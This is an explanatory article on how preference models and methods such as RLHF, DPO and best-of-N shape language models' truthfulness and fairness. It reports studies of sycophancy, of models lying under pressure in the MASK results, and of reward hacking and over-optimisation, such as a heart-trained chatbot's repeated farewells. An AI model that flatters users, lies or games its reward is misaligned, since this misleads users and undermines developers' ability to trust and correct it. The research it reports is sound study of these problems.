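# Human and synthetic preference models as training signals for truthfulness and fairness

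## What is a preference model?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and a possible answer and produces a single number estimating how much people would like that answer compared with others. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude build it from records in which a person or another AI model compared two answers to the same question and picked one. They then use the number as a reward when training the assistant, so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Developers also want those answers to be true and fair, but a preference for one answer over another is only indirect evidence of truth or fairness, and this causes many of the method's difficulties.

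### From predicting text to comparing answers

Developers first train a language model to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. They take a very large body of writing, much of it from web pages and books, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's internal parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The model learns grammar, a good deal of factual knowledge, and the mistakes that people commonly write down. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, which would state that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a false claim but an accurate prediction of what web pages contain.

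Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. It addresses a problem that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*: predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The obvious first step is to have people write good answers to a range of prompts, then train the model to imitate them with the same next-token objective as before. This helps, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the objective does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. The objective also pushes the model to copy the poor examples in the data along with the good ones.

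A rule that scores answers automatically would get around this, but people can write good ones only for some tasks. Software can check a sum, for example, or run a program against its tests. For a summary or a piece of advice, the available rules are crude. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and one that a person wrote, and Stiennon and colleagues cite several critics who found that it tracks human judgement poorly. Rules in plain language have a related problem. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith observe that rules seldom cover every case and can turn out badly when applied rigidly where they do not fit.

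Comparing answers is much easier for people than writing them. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on post-training, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. There is no correct poem, but a reader can still say which is better. Lambert argues that people can pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves, and that developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check against. Questions of fact don't quite fit that description because they do have a right answer, though the person comparing often doesn't know it.

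Researchers used the method on video games and simulated robots before applying it to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that people could recognise but could not write down as a formula or, in some cases, demonstrate. They showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2020, using about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their smaller model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times its size that had learned by imitation alone. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to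 the range of requests customers typed into an OpenAI test interface. The result was InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and the technique became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### Pairs, preference models, judges and policies

Suppose a user writes that matadors wave red capes because the colour red angers bulls, and asks the assistant to comment. The belief is false, since bulls see red poorly and charge at the movement of the cape. Answer A agrees with the user and adds a lively paragraph about red as a signal of danger. Answer B says that this is a common misconception and explains that bulls react to the movement. The belief is one of 266 misconceptions that *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) collects to test the choice between an answer that convincingly agrees with a mistaken user and one that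 corrects the mistake.

A preference pair consists of two answers and a label that marks the preferred one. The label is human if a person gives it and synthetic if a model generates it. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked with an assistant, saw two possible responses at each stage, and were instructed to choose the more helpful and honest one, so a single choice covered both qualities.

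The preference model learns from many such pairs. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model so that the preferred answer in each pair scores higher than the rejected one. A larger difference in score means a more confident prediction that the higher-scoring answer would be chosen. Only the differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Many papers, including that of Ouyang and colleagues, call this a reward model. Developers use one because it can score answers that nobody has read. Christiano and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically judge directly.

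*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper to use the term "preference model", tested when learning from comparisons beats learning by imitation. Learning from comparisons did clearly better where the answers formed a long scale from worse to better, as with the quality of summaries. The two approaches performed about the same where the data had only two grades, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Plain factual claims, which are either true or false, look more like the code than the summaries. This is only a reason for caution about expecting comparisons to have an advantage in training for truthfulness, because the experiment did not test such claims.

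A judge model is a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers. It needs no training on preference pairs because it follows instructions in its prompt, and changing those instructions can change the grades. For example, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave a language model written criteria and some worked examples and had it sort responses into seven types, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. Answer B would fall near the challenging end and answer A at the validating end. Developers often use a judge model to produce synthetic labels and then train a preference model on them. According to Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic trained the preference model for Claude 2 on a mixture of human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

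The language model trained using the preference model's scores is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses an action in a given situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. The policy writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If the preference model scores answer A above answer B, training pushes the policy towards agreeing with users about bulls, and quite possibly about other things they get wrong.

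### Preferred, true and fair

Evans and colleagues define a truthful system as one that states something only if it is true. Checking answer B against this standard requires knowledge of bulls but not of the model.

A model is honest if it asserts only what its own information supports, with matching confidence. A model whose training text contained only the myth could honestly give answer A, even though that answer is wrong. A model is dishonest if it explains the movement of the cape when someone asks neutrally but gives answer A to a user who seems attached to the myth. Askell and colleagues give a numerical version of the confidence requirement, in which 80 per cent of the claims that a model makes with 80 per cent confidence should be correct.

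People disagree about whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense, but researchers can measure something close enough to be useful. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first puts a model under pressure to make a false statement, for example by asking for text that would serve someone's interests better if it were false. It then asks the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms and counts a consistent answer as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, whether or not the statement is true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the scoring was done by an automated judge that agreed with the researchers' own labels in about 86 per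 cent of a validation sample. Even so, the opposite trends make it unlikely that honesty and accuracy are one property.

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness rather than honesty because they saw no way to infer what their model believed. Evans and colleagues also favour truthfulness as a standard, partly because a model rewarded for both honesty and a false statement could earn both rewards by believing the statement. They concede that a system that holds no beliefs and makes no statements satisfies both definitions perfectly. Developers therefore have to ask for useful answers as well as true ones, and for usefulness they rely heavily on preferences.

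This literature uses "fairness" for at least three separate demands. The first is that answers should not favour stereotypes. For example, a model should not assume that a nurse is a woman when nothing in the prompt suggests it. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this bias with two public test sets, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. The second is equal treatment of groups of users: someone who writes in halting English should get answer B as reliably as someone who writes fluently. The third is "equal and fair treatment of all individuals", which Askell and Carlsmith include in a list of values for Claude to weigh but don't define further.

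A third demand concerns opinions. If the user then asks whether governments should ban bullfighting, no fact settles the matter, and a fair answer in this sense represents the differing views people hold, not just those of whoever supplied the labels. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

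By these definitions an answer can be true without being preferred. Sharma and colleagues wrote some of their corrections as bare remarks, such as "I don't think that's right", and the Claude 2 preference model almost always scored an answer that agreed with the user's mistake higher. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts, but the corrections were equally true in both comparisons and differed only in how they were written.

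Truthfulness and fairness can also vary independently. An assistant that gives answer A to everybody treats all groups of users equally but misinforms them all. One that gives answer B and adds a jibe about Spaniards and cruelty is right about bulls but endorses a stereotype.

Agreeing with the user is sometimes correct. If the user had written that bulls react to the movement of the cape, the agreeing answer would have been true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues account for this by having their grader first sort the user's claim into one of seven categories, including valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, and a separate category for religious and value-based claims that evidence could not settle. Agreement counts against a response only if the claim called for correction.

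A preference label records none of these distinctions. It shows which answer somebody chose, but not why. The labeller may have known about bulls, liked the tone, or picked the longer answer. Lambert describes the resulting score as compressing helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with the labeller's psychology and culture and the design of the screen they worked on. A labeller who wants to choose the true answer still has to know which one it is, and the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment could not look anything up. A single label also can't show whether users are treated equally, because it compares two answers to one prompt, and equal treatment is a relation between the answers that many different users get.

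Which answer counts as preferred also depends on the instructions given to labellers. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same labeller could therefore follow the instructions both times and prefer different answers to the same prompt. Labellers also marked whether an output invented facts or denigrated a protected class, but the reward model trained only on the rankings. Labellers preferred the finished model's outputs to GPT-3's, and the model was more often truthful, but it did not do significantly better on two stereotype tests.

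Who does the choosing, and in what setting, also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared existing sets of human labels, including Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differing values. For cases where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers to the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the labellers.

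## How does a preference label change a model's behaviour?

Developers usually fit a preference model to the labels, then train the policy on that model's scores. The mathematics of these two stages explains how a response favoured by a modest majority of raters can become one that the trained policy gives almost every time.

### From labels to scores

Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about bulls, and 60 of them choose answer A, which wrongly agrees with the user. To turn such counts into scores, developers mostly use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that

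$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of one point gives 73 per cent, and a gap of three points gives 95 per cent. Conversely, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 60 per cent preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

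Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way of fitting a preference model to such gaps. For each preference pair, with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs. In the bull example, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.693. A gap of 0.405 lowers it to 0.673. A gap of 2 raises it to 0.927, because the 40 labels for answer B then become very costly. The minimum lies exactly at 0.405. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove the general version: if the labels really follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there are enough of them, minimising this loss recovers the true scores.

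Human preferences fit the formula only loosely. Lambert notes that they drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the answers are complex. No set of scores can reproduce a circle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The score gap also does not show why A was chosen 60 per cent of the time. Sixty firm supporters of A and 40 firm supporters of B produce the same gap of 0.405 as 100 people who would each choose A six times in ten. This difference matters a lot when the raters come from groups with different values.

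The way developers record the labels also affects the gap. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) labelled synthetic pairs by having a judge model compare each pair 32 times and keeping only the majority verdict. This rule records a 60–40 split in favour of A as a win for A. If every such split were recorded this way, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and only the model's limits and the length of training would stop the gap from growing.

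### From scores to a policy

If training maximised the score alone, the best policy would give the top-scoring answer every time. Xiao and colleagues point out that a 51–49 split among raters would then be enough to eliminate the minority's answer. Developers therefore maximise the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

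Here π is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For each answer the policy writes, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and positive otherwise. The weight β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

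In the bull example, suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often. Moving to 98 per cent A raises the average score by about 0.20 and the KL divergence by about 0.61. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.06, so the move improves the training objective overall. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.61, about three times the gain in score, so the move makes the objective worse.

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the preference model is accurate and preserves some variety in the output. Developers can't optimise this objective by simple calculus, because text consists of separate tokens and one answer can't change smoothly into another. They instead use reinforcement learning, often an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The reward for each answer is its score minus β times its log-probability ratio, and the algorithm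 raises the probability of answers whose reward was higher than expected.

A perfect version of this training has a known result:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is best because the objective can be rewritten, using this formula, as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

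Some papers define β the opposite way in this formula. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula to prove when training makes a model more sycophantic. There, β stands for optimisation strength, so the paper's exp(βr) is exp(r/β) here.

For two answers, the formula multiplies the old odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). If r_A − r_B is ln(0.6/0.4), the multiplier is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β, where 1/β is the optimisation strength. The multiplier is 1.5 at strength 1, about 7.6 at strength 5 and about 57.7 at strength 10. If A and B start out equally likely, A's share of the answers becomes 60, 88 and 98 per cent respectively.

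| Optimisation strength (1/β) | β | A's share, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 88% | 65% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 75% |

So, as Xiao and colleagues observe, the trained policy matches the raters' preferences only when the strength is 1 and the starting model favours neither answer. They also calculate that at β = 0.1, a 70 per cent preference among raters becomes a preference of more than 99 per cent in the policy. Such values of β are ordinary. In one of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues tried β from 0.05 to 5, which corresponds to strengths from 20 down to 0.2.

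For a question of fact, matching the raters would be the wrong goal. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a language model should be aware of but not assert in half of its answers. Strong optimisation magnifies the majority's choice, whatever it is. If 60 per cent of the raters had chosen answer B, optimisation at strength 10 would have made the model give the truth about bulls 98 per cent of the time. On a matter of opinion, such as whether governments should ban bullfighting, the same optimisation would nearly eliminate a view that 40 per cent of the raters hold.

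The table describes an ideal optimum, but training usually stops before reaching it. The scores are also imperfect. Xiao and colleagues note that preference models tend to overfit their training pairs, in which case β serves partly to rescale the scores, and strength 1 loses its special meaning.

A label's effect also depends on how probable the model finds each answer before preference training. When Xiao and colleagues drew two random answers to the same prompt and compared their probabilities under Llama-2-7B before this training, one answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect length is responsible, since each extra token makes a text less probable. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that two particular answers start out equally probable, but two kinds of answer can, such as all those that agree with the user and all those that correct the user.

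Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that favours varied output. At the optimum, the trained model would match the preference model's shares exactly. Without further limits, the term produced unnatural text, including one answer that repeated the word "thank" dozens of times. They then applied it only to answers that the reference model assigned at least a minimum probability. This version reduced a measure of mismatch by 29 per cent on one model and 41 per cent on another, compared with standard training.

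### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is Z(x), which is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of π*, and writing $s(y)$ for what remains of the score, gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

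$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the same loss that fits a preference model, with β times a log-probability ratio in place of the score. Computing it requires the probability of each answer in a pair under both the policy and the reference model. Language models give these probabilities directly, so developers need neither a separate preference model nor reinforcement learning. The policy also serves as the preference model, with its log-ratio acting as an implicit reward.

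At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the implicit reward gap is zero. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the ranking is corrected. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

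DPO gives the same result as the two-stage method. In the bull example, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is 0.405. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of A must rise by 4.05 to produce that gap, which increases A's share from 50 to 98 per cent.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, used as the judge, rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. Xiao and colleagues cite several later comparisons in which DPO did worse than training with a separate preference model, possibly because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs while the model's own answers change during training.

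Any two language models define an implicit reward in this way, even if nobody trained one from the other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) computed a weighted version of the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, "Freedom" scored highest out of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest. The implicit reward is useful for comparing models because it lists what training would have to encourage and discourage to turn one into the other.

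None of these formulas contains a term for who supplied the label, so any difference between the effects of human and synthetic labels has to come from the prompts, the answers and the choices between them. Banerjee and colleagues used the same DPO loss to train models on human pairs and on synthetic ones.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a preference model without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the reference model writes N answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

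Only the order of the scores matters here. If answer A scores higher than answer B and the reference model produces them equally often, the user gets A unless all N attempts are B, so A's share is 75 per cent at N = 2 and 94 per cent at N = 4. The share is the same whether 51 or 90 per cent of raters preferred A, as long as the preference model ranks the answers correctly.

Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N reweights answers by rank when many different answers are possible. If U is the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, and there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by $N\,U^{N-1}$. At N = 16, an answer at the top becomes about 16 times as likely, and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

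In best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence from the reference model is log N − (N−1)/N, which grows slowly, from about 1.8 at N = 16 to 3.9 at N = 128. The method takes a lot of compute because the model must generate N answers for every one that a user reads. Rafailov and colleagues found that gains in a dialogue task levelled off at about N = 128, and they considered the method impractical for everyday use even at moderate N. Developers can avoid the repeated computation by training the policy on the selected answers.

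### Thumbs-up labels and direct grades

Most chatbot users never compare two answers, but a few rate a single answer by pressing a button under it. The rated answer is not paired with a rejected one, so the pairwise loss does not apply.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), trains a policy directly on answers marked desirable or undesirable. The name refers to two psychologists who found that people weigh gains and losses differently. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the method in compact form. If ρ is the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for an answer, and $z_0$ is a baseline, the value of the answer is

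$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho)\big) & \text{if undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

KTO training raises the average value, which makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable. The value curve flattens at both ends, so an answer that is already far on the correct side of the baseline has little further effect. The weights λ let developers count bad answers more heavily than good ones, or compensate for having few of either. In the KTO paper's experiments, the method matched or beat methods that use pairs of answers.

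A second approach is to fit a preference model to the single labels. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart emoji that users can attach to a message from the company's chatbot. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers collected a million labelled messages, over-representing those with hearts at 10 per cent, and trained a model to predict the probability of a heart.

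Without pairs, it is harder to tell whether a user liked the answer, the topic or the earlier conversation. To measure the effect, Han and colleagues randomly discarded one answer from each pair in an existing set of human preference data. A model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the heart model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

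Developers can also have a judge model grade each answer and use the grade directly as r. This skips the labelled pairs and the fitting stage but leaves the rest of the objective unchanged. But a grade out of ten is not a log-odds, so an optimisation strength of 1 no longer corresponds to anyone's rate of preference, and developers have to find a suitable β by trial and error.

### Combining several signals

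Developers who want helpful, safe and true answers often train on several scores at once. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, $r = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots$. The formula for the best policy exponentiates this sum, which gives a product of exponentials in which each signal has its own optimisation strength, $w_k/\beta$. Doubling one weight strengthens that signal as much as halving β would, but doesn't change the strength of the others.

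Under strong optimisation, a small change in how training signals are weighted can change which answer a model usually gives. Suppose the preference model favours answer A by 0.405 points and a fact-checking signal favours answer B by one point. If the model initially gives both answers equally often and the optimisation strength is 10, weighting the fact-checking signal at 0.3 leaves A ahead by 0.105, and the trained model gives A 74 per cent of the time. Raising that weight to 0.5 puts B ahead by 0.095, and the model gives A only 28 per cent of the time.

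Han and colleagues tested such a trade-off on live users. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave the heart model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each score applied to its own set of prompts, so the weights set the mix of training tasks more than they combined scores for each answer. In a test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent at 0.3.

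The average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 and then to 1.28. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that scores 0.07 points lower than the original would win about 48 per cent of comparisons with it, and one that scores 0.25 points lower would win about 44 per cent. These win rates give a better idea of the size of the drop than the 4 to 16 per cent loss that Han and colleagues report, because percentages mean little on a scale with no natural zero. The rate of safety violations rose from 11.4 per cent to just under 13 per cent in both versions.

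The responses also became more cheerful, and some in the high-weight version became odd. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, instead of using a fixed mixture.

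### Over-optimisation

The farewells are an example of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it should measure has begun to fall. A preference model learns from a limited set of answers and makes errors on others. Training moves the policy towards answers that score unusually high, and some of them do so because of these errors.

The effect is hard to measure with human raters because tracking true quality throughout training takes an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by replacing the humans with a preference model. They treated this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against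 each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then declined, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constant a describes the initial gain, and b describes the rate at which it erodes (they are α and β in the original, unrelated to the penalty weight). For best-of-N, the peak comes at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose that curve using data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

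In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so one KL limit does not suit both methods.

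Optimising an imperfect score does not always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. The ranking is still right, so best-of-N does no harm at any N. Gao and colleagues considered a score equal to true quality plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution, part of the optimisation is wasted on selecting lucky noise, but true quality still rises. For true quality to fall, the score must have other kinds of error, such as errors that become larger or more frequent among the highest-scoring answers. A tendency to reward persuasive falsehoods could have that effect, because optimisation would select the most persuasive ones.

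Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true scores, and the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a crowd. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of log n. If K is smaller than log M, the policy cannot move far enough to use what the labels contain. If K is larger, the extra movement has no information behind it and risks over-optimisation. Developers should therefore raise the KL limit in step with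 the logarithm of the number of labels.

The returns on extra labels are very low under this rule. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and the results ruled out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The exact shape is less certain, because plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiment also reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and it used no human labels, so the rule still needs testing under the conditions in which developers would use it.

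Methods without a separate preference model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for DPO's tendency to favour long answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

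Written criteria do not remove this problem either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used grades against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, as the reward. In a run on medical questions, the training grade and the score on a separate, harder medical test rose together until about step 240, when the test score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The training grade went on to reach 72 per cent, but the test score had fallen by step 600. In a similar run on science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

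Better judges may not be enough either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judge models that reason before grading do better on held-out comparisons than those that answer at once, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them. It also describes work in which developers slowed over-optimisation by repeatedly retraining the preference model on new human feedback about the policy's latest answers, though each round helped less than the last.

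## How do people produce preference labels?

Paid workers produce most of the human labels for training widely used assistants, and developers usually hire them through a data company. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a typical contract, in which the developer and the data company agree on detailed written instructions and the labels then arrive in weekly batches for about six weeks. Developers also collect labels from ordinary users, who vote on answers inside an app.

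### Paid annotators

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a test that involved flagging sensitive text, ranking answers, and replying to delicate prompts. The researchers favoured candidates whose flags and rankings matched their own at least 75 per cent of the time. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

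Anthropic vetted its workers more lightly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it recruited mainly on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 workers in the United States initially supplied some 80 per cent of the data. The researchers checked samples of these workers' writing, but not their choices, because they guessed that good writers would also be good judges. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

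Anthropic and OpenAI collected preference labels through different interfaces. Anthropic's workers continued each conversation from the reply they preferred and marked how strong the preference was. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. OpenAI's contractors saw one answer at a time, rated its quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about its faults. They then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor rank each set, so the data rarely showed where a second contractor would have disagreed.

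Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. They could have caught these by clicking the links, so they probably also missed subtler falsehoods.

### InstructGPT as an early test

OpenAI gave its contractors fuller instructions about truth and harm, at least for the final evaluation, where truthfulness and harmlessness took priority over helpfulness. Contractors could favour a less truthful or more harmful answer only if it was much more helpful, the difference in truthfulness or harm was slight, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer had to reject the premise, not say that the reasons were unclear. The definition of harmlessness covered part of fairness, since it ruled out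 denigrating members of a group or using biased language about them.

InstructGPT was tested for both truthfulness and fairness, though the results are dated because the models were versions of GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT invented material in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. However, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

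OpenAI had also asked labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the researchers suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge even when there was little doubt. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. It also accepted false premises too readily, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions with false premises in the training data.

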